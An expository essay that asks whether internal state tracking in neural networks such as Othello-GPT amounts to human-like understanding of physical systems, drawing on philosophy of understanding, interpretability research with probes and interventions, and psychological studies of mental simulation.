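# Whether Internal State Tracking in AI Models Amounts to Human-Like Understanding of Physical Systems

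## The question and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence research, a *world model* is a system's internal record of which objects are in some part of the world, what state each is in, and how those states change. Researchers have found such records, or something close to them, inside several neural networks. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a variant of the GPT language model that learned to continue written lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board, but researchers can work out from the numbers inside it which squares hold a disc and whose disc it is. Does the network therefore understand the game? And if another network tracked every wheel in a clock or every planet in a solar system, would it understand that system in the way a person can?

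The answer has practical consequences. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. The doctor can't decide whether to trust the diagnosis from the model's 95% score on a medical benchmark, because a model can score well by using shortcuts that fail on unusual cases like this one. The doctor needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected. Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the view that the question is idle. They also reject describing models only in terms of statistics and matrix multiplication, since those terms fit good and absurd diagnoses equally well. They disagree, too, with people who apply the word "understanding" to language models in its ordinary human sense. Internal state tracking attracts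 attention in this debate partly because it seems to let researchers go beyond benchmark scores by looking inside the model.

### States and transitions

The *state* of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that affect what it does next. In Othello, these are the contents of the sixty-four squares and whose turn it is. The temperature of the room is not part of the state because it doesn't affect the game. A *transition* is a change from one state to the next, together with the rule that governs it. In Othello, a move adds a disc and flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. For planets around a sun, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and Newton's laws determine the transitions. The state must include velocities because two planets at the same position with different velocities will move to different places. *State tracking*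 means keeping an internal record of a system's state and updating it as the system changes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give these ideas a compact mathematical form. Let X be the set of possible input histories, for example all lists of moves, and let Φ be the set of states. A map φ assigns to each history x the state φ(x) in which that history ends. A set of questions and correct answers fits this structure if every correct answer y depends on the state alone:

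y = g(φ(x)), for some function g.

The history affects the answer only through the state. Φ and φ describe the physical system, and experiments must determine separately whether a given network contains anything that corresponds to them.

One of the test problems in the same paper is small enough to work by hand. An agent stands on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at 1. It can step right, which adds 1 to its position, step left, which subtracts 1, or stay where it is. It cannot step left from 1 or right from 5. Two short histories then run as follows:

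- right, right, left: 1 → 2 → 3 → 2
- right, left, right: 1 → 2 → 1 → 2

Both histories end at position 2, so φ gives them the same value, and any question about what the agent can do from then on must have the same answer in both cases. For example, it can take three steps to the right in a row but not four. The agent stood on position 3 in the first history but not in the second, so no function g of the state could return whether it has ever been there. The sequences in the experiment were 100 moves long. There are an enormous number of such sequences, but every one ends in one of five states, so a record of the state takes far less information than a record of the moves.

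Right answers about the next move do not prove that a network keeps such a record. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a network that distinguished only "left end", "middle" and "right end" could list the legal moves without error whenever its label was correct. It would have trouble keeping the label correct, because a step right from "middle" only sometimes reaches the end. Longer continuations can distinguish positions that allow the same next moves. For example, two steps left are possible from 3 but not from 2. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base a test on this principle in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations, and histories that reach different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be a long one.

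A version of Connect Four shows how badly a test can mislead if it checks only whether a model's next move is legal. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks among the seven columns at random records nothing about the board, yet if the columns are 1,000 discs high, it makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

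### World models in the narrow sense

Arguments about state tracking and understanding rely on a narrow sense of "world model". In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) take it to mean internal representations that track objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three of the people behind Othello-GPT, use a weaker definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They require only that a network represent the current state in a nontrivial way, and leave the effects of actions to later work. They do insist that a system's internal workings matter. A program that predicted every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences would never make a mistake, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

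It is unclear how much the rules of change have to cover. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) uses the solar system to illustrate a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. At the bottom is the lookup table, which returns memorised answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Predicting that requires a simulator that includes the forces. Mitchell put language models' ability to follow who is doing what in a story at about the level of the orrery, and in 2025 knew of little evidence that they contain anything like a detailed causal simulator.

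The orrery seems to meet the narrow definition, at least if someone built one inside a network, because it has objects and states, and its gears embody a rule for getting from one state to the next. But it can't be used to answer *what-if questions*, questions about how a system would behave if some part of it were different. A network could therefore have a world model in the narrow sense and still lack the law that explains why the planets move as they do.

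"World model" is also a name for a range of products and engineering components. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found no consensus on the term's meaning. It uses the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers, which produce images or video; simulators, which carry states forward in time; and planners, which choose actions. OpenAI's video generator Sora is a renderer. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 also produces images frame by frame, but a user can move around in the scene. Marble, from World Labs, builds three-dimensional scenes, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can fill any of the three roles, depending on how users set it up.

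A video generator may produce a convincing bouncing ball without keeping a record of the ball's position and velocity. Li and colleagues similarly note that a network called a "world model" need not contain one. In other systems, engineers build in a state predictor on purpose. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design in which the world model is a separate module that fills in missing facts about the present state and predicts future states, so nobody has to search for it. The debate about understanding mostly concerns networks in which a world model would have formed during training rather than by design.

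### Probes and interventions

A *language model* is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical settings to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more probable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this objective reveals little about how the model meets it. The model might count which words tend to follow which, rely on *heuristics* (shortcut rules that give right answers in familiar cases without using a physical system's full state or the law that governs it), or form something richer.

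To find out, researchers study the model's *internal activity*. The model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers change with every input, while the settings stay fixed after training.

A *probe* is a small separate model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network has learned to continue move sequences on the line of five positions. A researcher feeds it thousands of sequences, saves the activity after the last move of each, and labels each sample with the agent's true position. The probe learns to predict the label from the activity. If it then succeeds on new sequences, the activity contains information about the position. Researchers often use a *linear probe*, which can only add up the activity numbers with fixed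 weights, because a more powerful probe might find the list of moves in the activity and work out the position itself. Its success would then not show that the network tracks the position.

Even a linear probe can lead us to overstate what a network has computed. Li and colleagues therefore also require that an equally simple probe fail on the raw input. A linear probe can roughly recover some geographical and social facts from tables of how often words occur near one another. If a network receives such tables and a probe later finds geography in its activity, the network may only have passed that information along.

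A successful probe shows that an outside observer can recover a fact from the network's activity. As Wu (2026) stresses in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, this doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses the fact in its own processing. An *intervention* tests whether it does. The researcher changes the activity directly and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the five-position case, the researcher would wait until the agent is at position 2, overwrite the pattern for 2 with the pattern for 5, and see whether the network stops offering a step to the right.

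Beckmann and Queloz describe an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized language model. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and at pictures of it. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. An internal pattern counts as a *representation* here if it carries information about something and the system uses it as information about that thing. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, while the second requires interventions or other causal evidence.

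### From tracking to understanding

Several researchers have tied world models to understanding. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need vastly more practice, and suggested that the answer may lie in "internal models of how the world works". Mitchell wrote that "one thing that seems key to human understanding" is having internal models that capture causes and allow predictions. After describing the Othello work in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, concluded of language models that "to some extent, they do understand the world", though he noted that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

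Spelled out, the inference from state tracking to human-like understanding has three premises:

1. Human understanding of physical systems consists in tracking objects, their states and the transitions between those states.
2. Some AI models do this internally.
3. Whatever has what human understanding consists in understands in a human-like way.

If all three are true, some AI models understand physical systems in a human-like way. None of the three researchers puts the argument in this form. Gupta and Pruthi cite them all for the view that world models suggest human-like understanding, but that description fits Ng much better than Mitchell, who doubted that language models had the relevant kind of model. Ng's claim is also qualified. Wu observes that it does not commit Ng to thinking the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Many people would expect that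 ability of anyone who understands games.

The first premise must be that human understanding *consists in* tracking states. If understanding only *involves* tracking states, a network could track them and still lack the other ingredients of understanding. Reading, for example, involves telling letters apart, but a machine that sorts printed letters into bins does that without reading anything. Mitchell's phrase, "one thing that seems key", supports only the weaker premise that understanding involves tracking states, as does the everyday observation that people picture a mechanism when they think about it.

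If the weaker premise is true and understanding always requires state tracking, then learning that a network tracks states should make a person more confident that it understands, though this is far from proof. For example, someone who had put the chance of tracking at 50% and the chance of understanding at 10% should raise the chance of understanding to 20%, because all the cases of understanding fall within the 50% in which the network tracks states.

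One can also keep "consists in" and draw a weaker conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish grades of understanding and say that a model has "state-of-the-world understanding" if it links facts internally and follows changes in the world. They rank this above merely having concepts and below grasping principles. On this view, state tracking amounts to a real but limited form of understanding, and the dispute is then about how much of human understanding it covers.

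Premise 2 has to be tested by experiment, and it contains several claims, since a network might store a state without using it, or use it without updating it reliably. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition if "human-like" means "of the same kind". It becomes risky once people also expect the model to have a person's other abilities. Someone who can explain a machine can usually also predict its behavior and find its faults, so one of these abilities is fair evidence for the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference fails for language models, because they run many mechanisms of uneven quality in parallel, and a sound one may not control the output.

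Gupta and Pruthi criticize premise 1. They reject the inference but accept that AI models may well come to understand through mechanisms that go beyond world models or differ from them entirely. They also regard world-model research as the most significant step so far towards a theory of machine understanding. They object that a complete record of states and transitions can leave out what a person who understands has grasped, and they argue this through three cases: a computer built from dominoes, mathematical proofs, and Bohr's theory of the atom. They decline to define understanding because, they say, philosophers have not agreed on a definition and imposing one would make the argument seem more precise than it is. A single sound counterexample about a physical system would defeat "consists in" as a general claim. But Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that their cases are selective and that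 other accounts of understanding may fit world models better.

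## What it means to understand something

Philosophers have offered many accounts of understanding besides the ones Gupta and Pruthi rely on. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues report that philosophers often start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. Wittgenstein spoke of "seeing connections", and the Latin behind "comprehension" means seizing things together. The accounts differ on what the connections are and what it takes to see them.

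Seeing connections is different from knowing many facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can learn that it is raining by opening their eyes, without knowing why it is raining, what rain consists of or when it will stop. But someone who understands why a coffee cup spilled has connected the spill with something else, such as a knee that jolted the table. Learning the cup's color, weight and price would add to that person's knowledge without improving their understanding of the spill.

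The word "seeing" can suggest a feeling, and for a time this made philosophers wary of the concept of understanding. Carl Hempel, a leading philosopher of science in the mid-twentieth century, hesitated to tie explanation to understanding because a poor explanation can leave someone feeling that everything now makes sense, as conspiracy theories often do. Michael Friedman answered in 1974 that understanding can have a psychological element without being subjective. Knowledge involves belief, which is psychological, yet few people conclude that knowledge is subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other. If he is right, one can ask whether a machine understands something without first settling whether it has an "aha!" experience.

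### Causes and what-if questions

On the traditional view, understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. The philosopher Stephen Grimm gives the example of an eclipse in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*. On this view, someone who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why by learning that the Moon passed between the Sun and the Earth. Grimm's own account is based on *dependence*, a broader category that includes causation. A table's stability, for example, depends on where its legs stand, but the legs don't cause the stability in the way that a knee bumping the table causes a spill.

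Philosophers disagree about where these connections are. For Hempel, to explain why a metal bar rusted is to infer the sentence "the bar rusted" from sentences about the damp air, the bar's composition and a law that links them, so the connections hold between things a person accepts. On Grimm's view, they hold between the moisture and the metal. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, reports Linda Zagzebski's argument for an internal view, which is that nobody could "see" a connection that isn't before the mind. John Greco's distinction between the *object* of understanding and its *vehicle* offers a reply. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle that helps a reader understand the streets, which are the object. In the same way, a network's internal record of a planet's position could at most be a vehicle for understanding the planet. A map in a closed drawer gives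 nobody any understanding, so finding such a record is not enough to show that a network understands.

For James Woodward, "seeing" or "grasping" something comes down to being able to answer what-if questions about it. In the eclipse example, most new moons pass without an eclipse because the Moon's orbit is tilted by about five degrees against the Earth's. Someone who understands eclipses can work out that without this tilt there would be a solar eclipse somewhere on Earth every month, and that a Moon half as wide could never cover the Sun completely. A perfect list of future eclipse dates would not be enough to work out either. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point when he wrote that understanding locates a thing "in a network of possibility".

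On Grimm's and Woodward's accounts, state tracking contributes to understanding only if the rule for getting from one state to the next reflects what the real change depends on. The orrery from Mitchell's scale of models does badly by this standard. A gear moves its brass Mars, so the motion doesn't depend on the brass Sun in the way the real planet's motion depends on the real Sun.

### Unification, insight and compression

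Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that understanding comes from *unification*, the explanation of many things by few principles. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) gives the standard example of Newton's laws, which cover both cannonballs on Earth and distant planets. The faster a cannonball is fired from a high mountain, the further away it lands. At a high enough speed (ignoring the air), the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls, so it orbits the Earth as the Moon does. For Kitcher, science advances understanding by using the same patterns of reasoning again and again, which reduces the number of facts that people have to accept without explanation.

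Unification also affects what counts as evidence. Ioannis Votsis calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if it joins independent claims, so that evidence for one part doesn't support the rest. Measurements of falling cannonballs support Newton's predictions about the Moon. If a theory had one rule for cannonballs and an unrelated one for moons, those measurements wouldn't support its predictions about the Moon, even if both rules were accurate. A network could have the same problem if it tracked thrown balls with one mechanism and planets with another. Even if it tracked both correctly, it would lack the unification that Friedman and Kitcher look for.

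De Regt's account is about how people use a theory, and especially their ability to work through a model qualitatively in their minds, without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases can reason that heating a sealed can of air makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. A program that followed the position and velocity of every molecule would get the pressure right to many decimal places, but only by computing an enormous number of collisions. It would track the state of the gas far better than any physicist could, but it need not contain anything that corresponds to the physicist's short chain of reasoning.

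State tracking does best if understanding is *compression*, as Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes. Imagine a table that lists how far an object has fallen in a vacuum at every tenth of a second for ten seconds. It has 100 entries, the longest of them about 490 meters, and at five digits each (to the nearest centimeter) they take up 500 digits. The formula d = ½gt² takes up about ten symbols. If the measurements stray from it by a few centimeters, one can store the errors too, at a digit and a sign each, which makes roughly 210 symbols in all. Freeborn states the general condition in terms of description lengths:

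L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

L(D) is the length of the plain list of data, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis doesn't explain. Ten times as many measurements would make the list ten times as long without changing the hypothesis.

A record of states can compress in this way, as it does for the long histories on the line of five positions. But compression alone is too easy to achieve to count as understanding. Freeborn points out that an image classifier that recognizes objects by their usual backgrounds has also compressed its training data, because it has found a regularity there, though one that has little to do with the objects. For a related reason, Chen and colleagues describe Wilkenfeld's account as a hybrid, since it requires both a certain kind of internal representation and the ability to use it.

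### Degrees, and whether understanding has to be true

People can understand the same thing to different degrees, as the history of astronomy shows. Freeborn starts with Tycho Brahe, whose tables listed where Mars had been. Brahe could predict where it would be next by extending the numbers, which Freeborn counts as very limited understanding. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but he had to accept the ellipse without explanation. Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gauss could partly explain why the force weakens that way. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere. Doubling the sphere's radius quadruples its area, so the influence at any one spot is a quarter as strong.

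Kitcher's view implies that a model that includes Newton's laws is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Someone who identifies understanding with ability would compare the range of questions each model can answer. The model with Newton's laws also ranks higher by this standard, though the two standards needn't always give the same ranking.

All these models are also false in places. Kepler's ellipses leave out the pull of the planets on one another, and Newton's theory lacks the corrections that Einstein's supplies. Physics teachers go further and describe planes without friction. On such a plane, tilted at 30 degrees, every block speeds up by 4.9 meters per second each second, whatever it weighs. No real slope is like this, yet the example helps students understand real slopes. Some philosophers conclude that understanding doesn't have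 to be true. Their opponents, the "factivists", reply that an idealization helps because of what is true in it. On this view, the frictionless plane helps students because it shows them how much of gravity's pull acts along the slope.

The dispute affects how inaccurate a network's internal record can be and still count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz take the factivist side, since they tie understanding to connections that hold in the actual world. Freeborn requires only that a model be adequate for the purpose it is used for. Under that standard, a network could have a few details wrong and still understand what it needs to, but we would have to specify the purpose before we could say whether it understood.

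### A framework for questions about machines

Chen and colleagues offer a procedure for people who disagree about these accounts, without choosing among them. Every claim about machine understanding has the form "S understands T", and the procedure begins by specifying S and T. S is the system, which might be a whole class of networks, one trained network, a network together with tools such as a physics simulator, or a network and its human user taken as a unit. T is the target, which can be as broad as "gravity" or as narrow as "how far a dropped stone falls in two seconds".

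The next step is to choose an account of understanding. On a *model-based account*, understanding consists in having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Hempel's inferences and Kitcher's principles fit most easily here. On an *ability-based account*, understanding consists in what the system can do, such as answering Woodward's what-if questions. Either kind of account can add requirements about the system's history (whether its model or ability came from contact with the target) or its subjective experience. The following step is to check the evidence against the claim, narrowing S or T if the evidence covers less, and the last is to decide whether S understands T.

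Checking for understanding requires distinguishing what *constitutes* it from what is only *evidence* for it. A thermometer reading, for example, is evidence of a fever, but the fever itself is the body's raised temperature. On a model-based account, a test score is likewise only evidence of understanding. On an ability-based account, succeeding at the right tasks is understanding, although a particular test may still be only evidence of a wider ability.

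To show why this matters, Chen and colleagues invent two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects the observed distances in the table. Two imaginary scientists agree on all the facts but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark, who thinks that performance at least partly constitutes understanding, chooses LOOK-UP, while Dr Decode, who treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding, chooses EQUATION.

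A model-based account supports Dr Decode, because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not. That difference would remain even if both answered every question correctly. An ability-based account could favor either system, depending on which ability it requires. If that ability is doing well on this test, it favors LOOK-UP, which scored seven points higher. But suppose the table has entries for one second and two seconds, and a question asks about one and a half. LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 1.5², or about 11.0 meters. Even if LOOK-UP took the midpoint between its neighboring entries, it would give about 12.3 meters, assuming those entries were close to the formula's 4.9 and 19.6. An ability-based account that requires success on new cases therefore also favors EQUATION.

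The extra requirements help less in judging the two programs. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it has a direct historical link to falling objects, and one might say it understands those particular falls, though hardly gravity. The example leaves out where EQUATION came from, so people who disagree about the two programs may be assuming different histories. Requiring subjective experience doesn't readily settle whether either program understands.

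EQUATION would do worse on Woodward's test than Chen and colleagues' discussion suggests. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the formula implies that the object would fall 3.2 meters in two seconds. But the program accepts only a time as input, so it can't give that answer until somebody changes g. Even a one-line program can contain the right dependence without being able to answer questions about it.

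Neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION tracks a state, since both go directly from a time to a distance. A program that tracked the object's state would store how far it has fallen and how fast it is moving. Every hundredth of a second, the program would add 0.098 meters per second to the speed, then use the new speed to update the distance. After one second, the distance would be 4.95 meters, close to the formula's 4.9. One could argue that this program represents the cause of the motion better than EQUATION does, because it includes gravity's effect at each moment, while EQUATION gives only the total. If the program instead looked up each new state in a table, its record would be just as accurate for falls in the table, but all the objections to LOOK-UP would apply to it. For falling objects, the case for counting state tracking as understanding therefore depends on whether the program calculates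 its updates or looks them up.

### State tracking as a grade of understanding

Some accounts treat state tracking as a distinct kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding in language models into three tiers, each with its own kind of internal mechanism. The lowest is *conceptual understanding*, which a model has when one internal pattern unites the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge.

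The middle tier, *state-of-the-world understanding*, is about how things happen to be. A model has to link two concepts to represent the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, whereas being unmarried is already part of the concept of a bachelor. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding *static* if the links are fixed once training ends, and *dynamic* if the model updates its record while it works. Othello-GPT is their example of the dynamic kind. They credit it with understanding rather than just a list of squares, partly because they find evidence that it treats the squares together as a system.

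In *principled understanding*, the highest tier, a model has stopped relying on stored facts and found a procedure that generates them. The best example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The training set contained only some of the possible sums. At first the network memorized these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

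When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it was adding angles. It treats each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to the full circle, so that 55 steps followed by 71 steps end at the same point as 13 steps. It then gives each candidate answer c a score that behaves roughly like

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With k = 1 the peak is broad, and 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. Higher values of k give sharper peaks but more of them. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer does well on all five.

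Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for understanding. It brings many facts under one principle, as Friedman and Kitcher require, compresses them, as Wilkenfeld requires, and lets the network handle new cases. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the circuit doesn't change after training. Working out an unfamiliar rule on the spot would take a more "fluid" kind. The example is also limited as evidence about physical systems, because nothing causes 55 and 71 to make 13, and so success at addition can't show that a network grasps why anything happens.

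It is a little unclear which tier the rules of change belong to. A network can't keep its record of a board up to date unless some part of it reproduces the effect of the rule for flipping discs. If it does this with one compact procedure, it seems to have reached the top tier for this rule, but if it uses a large collection of special cases, it has a dynamic record without a principle behind it. To place a state tracker in the hierarchy, researchers would have to find out how it updates its record as well as what it records.

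Freeborn sets a single standard, *systematic understanding*, and allows for degrees of it. A system S understands a property p of a target T if it meets four conditions:

1. S contains a model that is adequate for some aspect of T.
2. The model tracks p without memorizing it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the parts of the model with the parts of T.
4. S can use the model to derive p, at least approximately.

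One of Freeborn's examples is a physics student with a sample of unstable barium nuclei. The student's model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is the number of nuclei left and λ is a constant, so the same fraction decays every minute. The bridge principles link N to the nuclei and t to the laboratory clock, and a measurement of the half-life fixes λ. This kind of barium has a half-life of about two and a half minutes, so the student can predict that about a quarter of the sample will be left after five minutes without counting the nuclei at that point.

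To tell tracking from memorizing, Freeborn proposes a test of robustness. Take a situation ω and alter it in some way π that makes no difference to p. The system's prediction should stay about the same:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)).

If a student moved the barium to another bench, the model's forecast shouldn't change. A model that relied on incidental details of its training examples would tend to fail when those details changed.

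A network that tracks states and uses its record of them to make predictions can meet all four conditions, and Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT does. But the standard is deliberately minimal. It doesn't require the model to capture causes, and Freeborn leaves a causal version for later work. Someone who agrees with Grimm or Woodward could accept that a network has systematic understanding and still deny that it understands why the system behaves as it does.

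Freeborn's own experiment with Brahe's observations of Mars shows how much the result can depend on what people build into a model. One network learned to draw curves through the planet's longitude and latitude over time. It picked up real regularities, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but did not represent an orbit. A second system had to fit an ellipse that obeyed Kepler's law of areas. It estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093. Freeborn calls this a richer form of understanding but concedes that its source is debatable. The system found these values through training, but the programmer supplied Kepler's idea that planets move in ellipses.

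Freeborn argues that networks tend by default towards what the paper calls *fractured understanding*. They learn real regularities but store them as a patchwork, in variables that don't match the natural ones. Once the patchwork predicts well enough, ordinary training does little to reorganize it. The addition network did reorganize, with the help of a penalty on large internal settings that favored simpler solutions. Freeborn adds that much human understanding is patchy too. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. Fractured understanding may be close to the kind of understanding the physicist uses to catch a ball, but it is much further from the physicist's grasp of theory.

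### Idle representations and successful shortcuts

An obvious objection to model-based accounts is that a system might contain the right information but not use it. Chen and colleagues imagine that researchers find information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who keeps misapplying the law. Few people would say that this person understands it. Beckmann and Queloz consider a related worry about climate models, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a well-informed observer could identify jet streams from their numbers. Nobody would say that such a model understands jet streams, so it is unclear why a readable pattern in a network should count as understanding.

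The usual reply is to require that the representation affect what the system does. Beckmann and Queloz answer the jet-stream worry partly in this way, citing experiments in which changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board also changed its moves. Freeborn's fourth condition similarly holds that a system hasn't derived a fact if only an investigator's probe can extract it. This condition can be hard to apply. In another of Freeborn's examples, a network learns the shape of a torus (a ring doughnut), and a separate program turns the network's output into a surface and counts the holes. The paper treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If the program is the investigator's tool, the network never derives the number of holes.

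Even a representation that affects a model's output may not do so reliably. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of language models that contain a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. The circuit handles the argument's form correctly, but other mechanisms respond to its content and can override the circuit. The models accept a valid argument about apples and fruit more readily than an equally valid one with absurd premises about apples and institutions. A defender of model-based accounts can require that the right mechanism usually prevail. Chen and colleagues ask whether such requirements implicitly make ability a condition of understanding, and it is hard to see how they could avoid doing so.

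Ability-based accounts have a corresponding problem, because a system can succeed by using shortcuts. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that had learned to play a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Its performance plummeted after small changes to the game that would hardly bother a human player. The network had apparently been responding to patterns of pixels specific to the original game, with no general notion of a paddle or a ball, so anyone judging it by its original scores would have overestimated its understanding.

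An ability theorist can answer that the network never had the ability to begin with. Playing one version of a game is a narrow ability, and understanding the game requires a wider one, which the changed versions tested. This is a fair answer, and Chen and colleagues note that researchers often treat a failure to generalize as a failure of understanding. But every test is finite. A large enough lookup table could pass any test that its makers had foreseen, and developers who train a system to do well on a test make the test less informative. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author of the study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that researchers know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well but need a test of whether it has understood well. He adds that even defining understanding was a challenge.

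Chen and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internals can help here. Someone who knows that EQUATION computes 0.5gt² can predict its output for untested times. An ability theorist can accept such findings as evidence of a general ability without agreeing that the formula constitutes the understanding. In practice, the two camps may often want the same experiments.

They also have to make the same decision about the target, because no test can show that a system generalizes until somebody has said which changes ought to make a difference. Freeborn accepts that this depends on the investigator's interests. The color of a falling stone can safely be ignored, but whether the air can be ignored depends on the target. If the target is gravity, the air is a distraction and a program can leave it out, but if the target is how stones fall on Earth, LOOK-UP's table contains a real effect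 of the air that EQUATION lacks.

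## How people understand machines and moving objects

The claim that human understanding of physical systems consists of tracking their states is partly about psychology, and psychologists have debated a similar idea for decades. In 1943 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and use it to try things out before they happen. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, compare this with how engineers look for weak points in a bridge design before construction.

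The term *mental model* has since acquired two meanings, as Hegarty (2004) explains in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*. In the loose sense, a mental model is any knowledge that lets someone predict how a system will behave, including rules and memories of similar cases. In the strict sense, it is a representation with the same structure as the thing it represents, and a person draws conclusions by running it, which psychologists call *mental simulation*. Ullman (2026) adds in *Intuitive Physics* that each step of a simulation must correspond to a state the world would pass through. A computer can rotate an object by switching the rows and columns in a table of coordinates, but its intermediate steps don't correspond to a partly rotated object, so it hasn't simulated the rotation.

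Mental simulation in this sense is state tracking applied to an imagined future. If people understood physical systems entirely by simulating them, premise 1 would be true or nearly true.

### Pulleys, gears and tilted glasses

If people simulate motions mentally, longer motions should take longer to imagine. Daniel Schwartz and John Black showed people two interlocking gears, one with a knob and the other with a groove, and asked whether the knob and groove would meet when the gears turned. People took longer to answer the further the gears had to turn, as if they were rotating the gears in their minds at a steady speed. When they saw a schematic diagram rather than a realistic picture, people tended to compare distances along the rims instead.

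In Hegarty's pulley studies, people see a diagram of ropes, pulleys and a weight, and judge a statement such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise" (Hegarty and Sims, 1994). People took longer to judge statements about the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest for the lower one. All the parts of a real pulley system move at once when someone pulls the rope, so if people had pictured the whole system in motion and then inspected one pulley, each pulley should have taken about the same time. Their eye movements followed a similar pattern. When the question was about the middle pulley, they looked at it and at the rope and pulley above it, which come earlier in the chain of causes, but not at the parts further along.

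Hegarty concludes that people simulate a mechanism piece by piece, starting from the pull on the rope and working out what each part does to the next. This supports premise 1 only in part. People do represent the objects and work out how they move, but they follow the order in which each part's motion depends on another's, rather than the order of the system's states in time, because the parts all move together. A complete record of the system's successive states need not contain that order of dependence, though on Grimm's account a person needs to grasp it to understand the system.

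People can sometimes solve a physical problem by simulating it when they would otherwise get it wrong. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes an experiment by Schwartz about a wide glass and a narrow glass of the same height, filled to the same level. People were asked which glass has to tilt further before the water pours out. The correct answer is the narrow one. If the water stands 4 centimeters below the rim, a glass 8 centimeters wide pours at 45 degrees and one 4 centimeters wide at about 63 degrees, as long as the water still covers the bottom. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. When people closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water would reach the rim, they were almost always right. They evidently knew something about how water behaves that they could use only by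 simulating it.

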